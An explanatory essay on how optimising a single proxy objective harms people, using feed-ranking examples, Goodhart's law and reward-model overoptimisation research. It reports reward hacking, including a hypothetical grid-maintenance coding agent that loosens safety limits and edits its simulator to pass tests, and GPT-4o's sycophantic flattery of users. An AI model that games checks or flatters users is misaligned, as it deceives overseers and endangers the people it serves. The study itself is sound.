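# Justifying the harms of optimising a single objective in AI design

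## What it means to optimise one objective, and where the harm comes from

Optimisation is a way of making decisions by calculation. A person or an organisation lists the available options, picks a quantity to score them by, and searches for the option with the highest score. The method became prominent during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union used it to plan anything from producing wood to allocating aircraft on limited budgets. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by working through data, also uses optimisation. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its errors on the data are as small as the procedure can make them. Delivery firms now optimise their routes, investors their portfolios and social media companies their feeds.

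A system that makes one quantity as large as possible can damage things that the quantity does not measure, and even the thing its designers chose it to represent. Designers sometimes defend such damage by pointing to the good the system does overall. Whether this defence succeeds is an ethical question, but the answer depends on how the damage comes about. Understanding that requires knowing the parts of an optimisation problem.

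### The parts of the problem

Suppose designers build a service that ranks posts to maximise viewing time. Each time a viewer opens the app, the service fills the top two places on the screen. It has four posts to choose from (the figures are invented).

| Post | Predicted minutes watched | From an account the viewer follows? | Time well spent, if asked next day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair lesson | 4 | Yes | Yes |
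| A friend's news | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| False rumour that a local restaurant poisoned its guests | 6 | No | Yes |
| Crash-diet clip | 5 | No | No |

An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train a system to make as large as possible, here the total of predicted minutes. The *decision variable* is what the system chooses, here the pair of posts. A *constraint* is a limit that an option must meet however well it scores on the objective. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, write the general problem as maximising $f(x)$ subject to $g_i(x) \le 0$ and $h_j(x) = 0$, where $x$ is the decision, $f$ the objective and the $g$'s and $h$'s the constraints. For the ranking service, let $x_j$ be 1 if post $j$ gets a place and 0 if not, and let $m_j$ be its predicted minutes. The problem is to maximise $\sum_j m_j x_j$ subject to $\sum_j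 x_j = 2$.

The rumour and the diet clip score highest, at 11 minutes. If a rule requires at least one place to go to an account the viewer follows, that pair is ruled out, and the best remaining pair is the rumour and the repair lesson, at 10 minutes, one minute less. Real services face similar limits. Open Canada's *Online Harms Should Not Be Reframed as User Choices* reports that in August 2026 Meta settled a Californian case over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. Without admitting wrongdoing, Meta agreed, among other things, to a two-hour daily limit for under-18s that parents can lift. Written as a constraint, the limit is minutes used today minus 120 ≤ 0. Under a limit like this, a ranking system can still maximise viewing time up to the 120th minute.

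The *goal* is what the designer wants to bring about, whether or not anyone can measure it. Suppose the goal is for viewers to spend their time well. The app cannot measure that directly, so the designers use viewing time as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that serves as the objective in place of the goal. In the table the proxy is decent but imperfect, since it ranks the diet clip above the repair lesson. A *side effect* is a change that pursuing the objective causes in something the objective does not include, such as the trade the restaurant loses once the rumour spreads.

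*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for options that score higher on its objective. The pressure is low when a system chooses among four posts. It is much higher when the system has four million posts, more accurate predictions of what each viewer will watch, and thousands of trial adjustments to the ranking. The posts that reach the top will then be extreme examples of whatever keeps people watching. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, observe that organisations optimised metrics long before AI existed, and that AI is unusually efficient at it, perhaps too efficient.

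The example follows a real decision, which YouTube explained on its blog in 2012. Its search and suggestion features had until then been designed to drive views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks even if people soon abandoned them. YouTube now favoured videos that lengthened the viewer's session. The company reasoned that more watching was a sign of happier viewers and gave video makers more chances to earn money. *Agentic AI* (2026) presents these motives in two separate accounts of the change. One is that watch time was harder to inflate with misleading thumbnails, and the other is that it converts directly into advertising revenue. Viewing time is much more closely tied to advertising revenue than to happiness, so how good a proxy it is depends on which of the two was the goal.

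### Why designers settle on one number

A computer can search for the best option only if it can tell which of any two options is better. One number per option settles that. Two numbers may not. If one feed yields 11 minutes and a satisfaction score of 3, and another yields 10 minutes and a score of 4, neither wins until somebody decides how many minutes a point of satisfaction is worth, and after that decision there is a single number again. An objective can therefore have many ingredients and still be single in the sense that matters here. (A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company used many metrics to measure success. A company can do that and still order each feed by one combined score.)

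Training a neural network also requires a single number to optimise. Thomas and Uminsky explain that training means finding settings that reduce a cost function, a formula that measures how badly the model is doing. Viewing time suits this well because the app logs it automatically within seconds, whereas a viewer's trust in the service grows or declines over years and for many reasons at once.

A number also lets engineers compare versions of a system. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) gives watch time as the measure used in YouTube's A/B tests, live trials in which different groups of users get different versions.

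Managers can also give a team a numerical target. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer produced a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set a goal of raising users' time spent by 12 per cent the following year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). The Daily Journal reported that jurors also saw later "milestones" that projected daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that the company had given up time-spent goals, and he denied that the milestones reflected an effort to maximise scrolling. Whatever the milestones were for, a team can carry out an instruction to increase minutes by 15 per cent in three years and a manager can check the result, whereas an instruction to make people's evenings better is too vague for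 either.

### Four steps, each with a value judgement in it

Laufer and colleagues argue that an optimised decision is never the output of arithmetic alone, even if it can look that way. They follow an optimisation through four steps to show where people's values enter.

The first step is *modelling*, in which somebody writes down the objective, the decision variable and the constraints. The ranking service's objective counts viewers' minutes and leaves out the restaurant owner, so it already reflects a view about whose interests matter. The choice of decision variable also reflects a view, though a less obvious one. The model treats the order of posts as something the service sets and the viewer's habits as given, and Laufer and colleagues note that this framing leaves out the question of who should be in control. Viewers could have some of that control. Under the Meta settlement, for example,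 teenagers may choose a feed that Meta's algorithm does not order. Some constraints are physical, such as the number of posts that fit on a screen, but others exist because someone thought them right, such as a rule that favours accounts the viewer follows.

*Measuring* connects the symbols to the world. A transit planner's model may represent a bus by its capacity, route and fuel level. The ranking service records a person's evening as seconds of playback, and someone has to decide whether to count a phone left running on the kitchen table, and whether a minute of dismay counts the same as a minute of delight. Even the raw count needs interpretation, because people pay more attention to items at the top of a list, regardless of quality. Netflix's *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) lists this as a common pitfall in evaluating such systems. If the rumour was in first place when it got its six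 minutes, some of that time was due to its position.

The measuring step also determines whether a viewer's behaviour or stated wishes take priority when the two conflict. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the European Commission objects to TikTok's algorithm giving viewing time more weight than a user's express choice to see less of something. This is a preliminary view, which TikTok can still contest. The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* lists switching off viewing time as a signal among the remedies the Commission has suggested.

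*Computing* means finding the answer. Finding an exact answer often takes too long, so engineers either relax the problem or approximate. To relax a problem is to replace it with an easier one that permits every original option and more. In the toy problem, they could let $x_j$ be any value from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes an approximation in which one model selects candidate videos and another ranks them, so a video the first model doesn't select is never ranked.

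A good approximation method comes with a guarantee, for instance that its answer will reach at least 90 per cent of the best possible score. In the toy problem without the rule about followed accounts, two pairs meet that standard: the rumour with the diet clip (11 minutes) and the rumour with the repair lesson (10). The viewer will regret the diet clip, but the guarantee covers only minutes, so it gives no reason to prefer the pair with the repair lesson. The claim of a hidden value judgement is weakest at this step, since most shortcuts are harmless and engineers take them for speed. But somebody has still decided how to measure losses and which ones are too small to matter.

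*Applying* means deciding to act on the result. This assumes that the model's answer is also the right thing to do in the real world, which the model simplifies. The word "optimal" makes that assumption easy to miss. Applying the toy problem's answer also assumes that each visit is separate, but a viewer who watches the diet clip tonight gives the system evidence for showing another tomorrow. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes such a loop with videos about sadness, isolation and body image. A designer may decide not to use the system for these reasons, which is also a value judgement.

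Laufer and colleagues argue that people made these choices and can therefore be asked to defend them. They do not hold that the choices are bad in themselves, and nobody could build a ranking without them.

### Three sources of harm

The ranking service can do harm because *the proxy stops tracking the goal*. Viewing time may match time well spent for most posts but not for those the system ends up selecting, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The diet clip, for example, gets five minutes of viewing but leaves the viewer with regret the next day. By YouTube's own account, its old click-based ranking failed in this way. Whether watch time does better is, according to *Agentic AI*, a persistent and unresolved question in the research. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. Behavioural signals mostly record fast, emotional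 reactions, so algorithms that learn from them learn what people react to, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection.

In his testimony, Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) quotes his "basic assumption" that people will use a thing more if it is valuable. That may well be true, but using time as a measure of value requires the converse, that heavier use is a sign of value, and this does not follow. The opposing lawyer asked whether people also tend to use a thing more if it is addictive, and Zuckerberg said he did not think that applied.

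Harm can also occur when the objective leaves out something that matters, which we can call an *omitted value*. This can happen even if the proxy works perfectly. The viewer enjoyed the rumour and would say so the next day, but the restaurant still lost its customers. Thomas and Uminsky report a similar case from Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, in which maximising hours watched favoured conspiracy theories because people who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying stay on YouTube. The omitted value may be one the operator itself cares about. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) discusses news publishers with a public mission, for whom a feed tuned to engagement can reduce diversity or compromise editorial values.

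The distinction between these two sources of harm depends on how broadly we define the goal. If the service's goal were "everything that is good for everyone", the restaurant's losses would count as a failure of the proxy, and no values would be omitted. If the goal is what the designer actually wants to bring about, the two sources remain distinct, and fixing a proxy failure requires a better measure of the same goal, while fixing an omission requires attention to something beyond it.

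Finally, *the designer may know of the harm and accept it as a trade-off*. This can happen when someone notices a failing proxy or an omitted value and leaves it alone, but it can also happen when neither problem is present. For example, the designers might subtract two minutes for every viewer who loses sleep, run the ranking again, and find that the late-night feed still comes out ahead. The objective now includes the harm and the measurements are sound, but people still lose sleep because the feed's benefits outweigh the penalty in the total.

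This source is the hardest to establish from outside because it depends on what people knew, which is the subject of much of the recent litigation. Lee (2026) reports that jurors in New Mexico watched a deposition of Zuckerberg about what the company had learned from internal research on young users' bad experiences, and how it responded. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission said TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, though the findings are not final. Scientific American's *Do you think these social media apps are addictive?* reports that the Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable on the ground that their apps hook and harm young users, but being liable for a harm does not mean that a company decided to accept it.

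### The question

When, if ever, does the good done by optimising justify the harm? The answer may depend on where the harm comes from, because the arguments that could justify it differ by source.

When the proxy no longer tracks the goal, the benefit itself is in doubt. A designer who points to a billion extra hours of viewing has shown that the objective went up, but not that anyone is better off. When the objective omits a value, the benefit is still real, but it may go to viewers while the loss falls on a restaurant owner who never opened the app, and no one has yet compared the two. When the designer knew about the harm and accepted it, someone may have already made that comparison. Better facts or a better measure might then change nothing, and the remaining dispute is whether a designer may make that trade at all, and whether making it knowingly counts for or against the designer.

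## Proxies that stop tracking the goal

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote both versions and find the pattern in economics, education, scientific publishing and social media.

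In AI, the law often appears as *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way that defeats the goal. "Reward" is the usual name for the objective of a system that learns by trial and error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

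Under Goodhart's law, a system's real benefit can fall short of its measured benefit by widely varying amounts. In some cases the designer gets half the measured benefit, and in others the optimisation leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four failures that are all called Goodhart's law. The definitions below follow the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), and the examples concern a chatbot that a company trains to write answers people rate highly.

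| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal by some error, and selection favours the error too | The top-rated of a thousand answers is partly good and partly lucky in its rater |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it | Longer answers are better up to a page, so the chatbot learns to write ten pages |
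| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other | Informative answers tend to be long, so the chatbot pads uninformative ones |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the proxy | A firm pays raters to favour answers that mention its products |

Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate both the extremal and the causal mechanism, but the two need different fixes. A one-page limit solves the extremal problem, where length helps up to a page and then stops helping. In the causal case, length never made an answer better, so the chatbot will still pad its answers up to the limit.

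*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional failure with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. It calls this the easiest kind to correct, since anyone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount its scores. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the relation between proxy and goal changes sharply once the system moves outside the familiar range.

### The goal plus noise

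The regressional mechanism has a simple mathematical model. Let $G$ be the true value of an option, $M$ its measured value and $\xi$ the error, or noise:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the previous section's ranking service, $G$ could stand for how well a post uses a viewer's time and $M$ for its predicted viewing time, both on a common scale.

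The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average. $M$ has a variance of 2, so the highest $M$ among 10 posts averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.2. Since $G$ and $\xi$ have the same distribution, each contributes half of that average, so the winning post's true value averages about 1.1.

| Number of options | Measured value of the winner | True value of the winner | True value if the designer could select by $G$ |
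|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

In every row, half of the measured gain is noise, but the real gain keeps growing, so searching harder still helps. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that, for normal variables, the real share of the gain equals $\mathrm{Var}(G)/(\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi))$. If the noise had twice the standard deviation of the goal, the real share would be a fifth.

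Even this mild form of the law can change whether a harm appears justified. Suppose that showing the best of 100 posts harms people outside the service by 2 units on the same scale. The measured gain of 3.5 is larger than that harm, but the real gain of 1.8 is smaller.

### When more selection adds nothing or does damage

Under a normal distribution, huge errors are so rare that selection never comes to depend on them, but real errors can be huge more often. For example, the service might measure the value of posts perfectly except for one post in a thousand, where a logging fault, perhaps caused by phones left playing overnight, adds a random amount between 100 and 10,000 units. The best of 10 posts by $M$ then has an average true value of 1.5, and the best of 100 has 2.3. Both are better than with normal noise. But the average drops to 1.2 for the best of 1,000, because a batch of that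 size probably contains a faulty record, and a post with a faulty record always ranks first. For the best of 10,000, the average is about 0, the same as picking a post at random.

Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are rare but still likely enough to matter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the form Goodhart's law takes depends on how heavy the tail of the noise is compared with that of the goal. They keep only the options with the highest $M$ and check whether $M$ and $G$ still correlate among those. If the correlation is near zero, selecting harder on $M$ adds nothing, and they call this a *weak* Goodhart's law. If it is negative, selecting harder tends to lower $G$, and the law is *strong*.

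They obtain the weak form when the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's. Exponential noise is memoryless, which means that if an error exceeds a given size, the expected amount by which it does so is the same whatever that size is. So above a certain bar, a post's measured value gives no information about its true value. The average $G$ of the selected posts rises at first and then stays level.

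The strong form appears when the noise follows a power law, which has an even heavier tail. The expected excess then grows with the size of the error. Suppose a post needs an $M$ of at least 10. A post with $G = 1$ needs 9 units of noise, and a post with $G = 0$ needs 10. If the probability density of the noise falls with the fourth power of its size, the first post overshoots the bar by 4.5 on average and the second by 5, so the worthless post has the higher average score. As the bar rises, the average true value of the selected posts climbs, then drops sharply towards what it would have been with no selection.

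The proxy keeps tracking the goal if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. When both follow power laws and very good options are more common than very large errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers approaches 1, so the designer should select hard on the proxy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on how selective it is safe to be. If $\rho$ is the correlation between measure and goal across all options, selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ can backfire. A correlation of 0.9 allows selecting only about the top half, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are alarming for anyone who ranks millions of posts, but they do not hold for every distribution. In the paper's example with two power laws, a selector could select a fraction thousands of times smaller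 than this limit, around the top one in four million, before the strong effect set in.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a third form, the *benign* case, in which the correlation among the top scorers goes to zero but the goal keeps rising. This happens with normally distributed noise. Posts above a very high bar all have nearly the same $M$, so $M$ is of little use for ranking them, even though as a group they are far better than the rest.

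The later paper also redefines "strong" to cover only cases in which the average true value falls to its minimum, and calls a case weak if the average merely stays below its maximum. By that standard the power-law example above is weak, because the average returns to its starting level and falls no further. The choice of definition matters when judging a system, because a strong effect in the older sense may mean only that the last rounds of optimisation undid earlier gains, while in the newer sense it means that people would have been better off without any optimisation.

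Results that bad require noise that depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of $G$, but the errors for the worst options have the heaviest tails. Selecting for higher $M$ then yields worse and worse options, without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to accompany low true values, and the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the case where the noise is independent of the goal. The tail of the noise is therefore not enough to predict what optimisation will do.

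A recommender system can create this kind of dependence by changing its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose declared preferences drift towards whatever the user has already watched. The measure used to choose among recommendation algorithms gave the user's original taste ten times too much weight, and so underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, yet the candidate that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that a model this simple is not compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that a measure can have a 0.8 correlation with a goal and still select a candidate that does far worse on that goal than the best one available.

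### What happens when a chatbot optimises a reward model

Better evidence comes from the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, companies ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to maximise the reward model's score, which is a proxy for people's preferences.

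In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a model optimises such a proxy more and more strongly. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised answers against the small models and tracked the score from the large one, which they called the gold score. They did this in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n*, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

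With both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original one. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, $d$. The gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning,}$$

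where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. So a developer who overshoots the best stopping point by a factor of two or three can lose the entire gain.

If the proxy were just the goal plus independent normal noise, the gold score would have kept rising instead of falling. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores them inaccurately. The problem was smaller with larger reward models and with more training data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Surprisingly, a chatbot with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise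 more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The design leaves out two things. The first is the possible gap between people's judgments and their intentions. People may prefer an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, whereas a large reward model has no intentions for its scores to misrepresent. The second is the adversarial mechanism, in which a model deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues considered the models of 2022 too weak to do this, and cautioned that the curves might no longer hold once models do.

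*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that train a chatbot directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning still fitted when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score. Adding a correction for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. These methods evidently still rely on a proxy, since the preference data is itself one.

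How much more data helps was a question Gao and colleagues left open. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took it up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They treat the search for a good answer as picking the best of many independent normal draws with the help of noisy comparisons. From this they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

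$$\sqrt{\min\{\log C, K\}}$$

where $C$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence from the original model. Past a certain point extra optimisation is useless unless extra data comes with it.

In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log C}$. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.992$) and plain $\log C$ for 99.0%, which is too close to tell which form is right. Growth proportional to $C$ accounted for only 57.1%, so the data rule out anything close to it. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log C}$, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. Here too a model stood in for the humans, and the researchers selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of retraining the chatbot.

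### Two proxies in use

Outside the laboratory, a gold score is rarely available, but two well-documented cases show how proxies fail. In the first, the proxy was wrong from the start. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted future health costs instead.

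The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large hospital. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, in part because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated their needs. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Closing the gap would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

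In terms of $M = G + \xi$, the noise was lower on average for one group than for the other, which was enough to do harm without extreme selection. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the algorithm already predicted them well for both groups. The researchers had to change what it predicted. Working with the manufacturer, they tried predicting a combination of cost and health measures, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

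The second case is closer to the reward-model experiments. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

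According to the second, the update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People press thumbs-up for useful answers, which makes the button a reasonable proxy, but they also press it for agreeable ones. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI gave no figures for its diagnosis, and it made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the buttons contributed.

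According to the account of the testing, the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who got the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it launched the model. The A/B test was a weak check because it had the same flaw as the training signal. Users who enjoy flattery will favour a flattering model in both.

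### Objectives that score outcomes alone

OpenAI could undo its update within days. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, but argue that this will change as systems become more capable. Their argument concerns objectives they call *consequentialist*, in which the reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the system achieved it.

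A *consequentialist* objective, in the technical sense, scores the outcomes of actions. This differs from consequentialism in ethics, which judges acts by how good their consequences are. An objective that rewards only viewing time is consequentialist in the technical sense, though a consequentialist philosopher could think it appalling. Marklund and colleagues contrast such objectives with *deontological* ones, which score actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate what people do. Scoring outcomes is appealing because a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

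Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. The first, controlled by a random, untrained network, knows nothing about the world or about what people want. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and pursues a random objective. It knows the world very well and rearranges it into something nobody wants. The researchers call the first robot's level of performance the contemporary value and the second's, which is much lower, the primordial value. Catastrophe means falling below a safety threshold somewhere between the two.

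They then ask how much an objective must reflect about human preferences to keep a highly capable system above the threshold. Write $r^*$ for the designer's true preferences over outcomes and $\hat r$ for the objective. The answer is a lower bound on the information that $\hat r$ contains about $r^*$:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

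Here $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, while $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable system pursues an uninformed objective. $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a yes-or-no event with probability $x$, so the KL term compares two such events, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The quantity $p$ is the average chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where that chance is highest.

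The factor $1/p$ matters most. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective must in effect list enough safe outcomes to include an attainable one. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

Whether the total is prohibitive depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and a $p$ of one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any company could supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger quantities for a coding agent: describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might include millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are guesses. The bound also measures only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far less than a complete description of one contains. The two amounts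 are close only if safe outcomes are almost inconceivably rare among all possible ones.

A hypothetical coding agent maintains the software that runs a utility company's power grid. Its objective rewards it for having few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and modifies the simulator to keep passing the tests. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent could not do this because it would struggle to get any code change accepted. A designer who foresaw this trick could rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

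Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. This is hard to accept, because it means the agent could learn how bad one blackout is and still know nothing about a blackout that starts a minute later. Machine learning works only because what is learned from one case applies to similar ones. They acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version that sorts outcomes into groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group and independent rewards across groups. The bound keeps its form, but $p$ becomes the chance of attaining *some* outcome in a group.

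They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, so the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. But the conclusion depends heavily on that extreme case. Suppose instead that each outcome in a group of a million has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Then the chance that at least one is attainable is 63 per cent, and the factor $1/p$ drops from a million to about 1.6. A power grid presumably falls somewhere between these two cases. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers a vast number of possible log files, and a competent agent can surely reach one of them.

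The theorem also assumes that the states an agent can reach are unrelated to which states are good. Engineers work hard to make this false, for example by fitting circuit breakers that make dangerous states difficult to reach. The theorem thus identifies conditions under which a fixed objective leads a very capable system to disaster, but it does not establish that real power grids or real objectives meet those conditions.

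### How hard to optimise

Marklund and colleagues add a more hopeful result, *Goldilocks' law*. If the designer supplies any information at all, there is some objective and some level of optimisation pressure at which the system beats the contemporary value. This requires only that some uninformed policies can turn out better than others. Too much pressure leads to catastrophe, and too little leaves the benefit unclaimed. The curves of Gao and colleagues have the same shape. But the theorem shows only that a good level exists, not where it is.

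Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Developers cannot translate their intentions fully into an objective, and training never produces a model that satisfies its objective perfectly, because data, computing power and the model itself are all finite. Without a mathematical description of the resulting gap, a harmless proxy looks just like one that will fail under more pressure. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. (Penalties for moving away from the original model and stopping training early are two ways to impose one.)

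This is too strong as a universal claim. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the gold scores for $n$ up to 60,000. But they could do this only because they had a gold score. A company with only the proxy sees its score keep rising both before and after the turning point.

To rely on a system's benefits, a designer needs a measure, even an imperfect one, that tracks the goal and that the system did not optimise. It should be taken with the system optimising as hard as it will in use. Obermeyer and colleagues found such a measure in patients' records of chronic illness, which had been available all along. OpenAI had a few testers who were uneasy, but it gave more weight to its quantitative results.

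## Harm to what the objective leaves out

In the example of the false rumour, the ranking service makes a restaurant lose customers even if viewing time is a perfect proxy. The service in effect sacrifices the restaurant's business to gain viewing time. This differs from ignoring the restaurant, which people can do without harming it.

Without the rumour, the best pair of posts is the diet clip and the repair lesson, at 9 minutes per visit. The best pair with the rumour reaches 11, so protecting the restaurant would shorten each visit by 2 minutes. The objective does not include the restaurant's business, so the system will give up any amount of it to lengthen a visit by even 2 seconds. The more thoroughly a system searches, the more trade-offs like this it will find.

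An omitted value is in danger when protecting it uses up something scarce that could also raise the objective, such as places on a screen, money or people's time. If a harmless post earned more minutes than the rumour, the restaurant would avoid harm only by luck.

### Two goods and one budget

In a simple example, a designer cares about two goods, $a$ and $b$, which share a budget of 10, so $a + b \le 10$. At the start there is one unit of each, which leaves 8 units of the budget spare. The true value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The system's objective is $a$ alone. The last column of the table shows what happens if the true value is $\ln a + \ln b$ instead.

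| $a$ (the objective) | $b$ | True value with roots | True value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 3.79 | 1.56 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

Until $a$ reaches 9, the system can use the spare budget and leave $b$ alone. True value doubles from 2 to 4, and anyone checking on the system would conclude that $a$ was a fine objective. After that, each unit added to $a$ requires taking a unit from $b$, and true value drops to 3.16. The highest true value the designer could have had is 4.47, with 5 of each.

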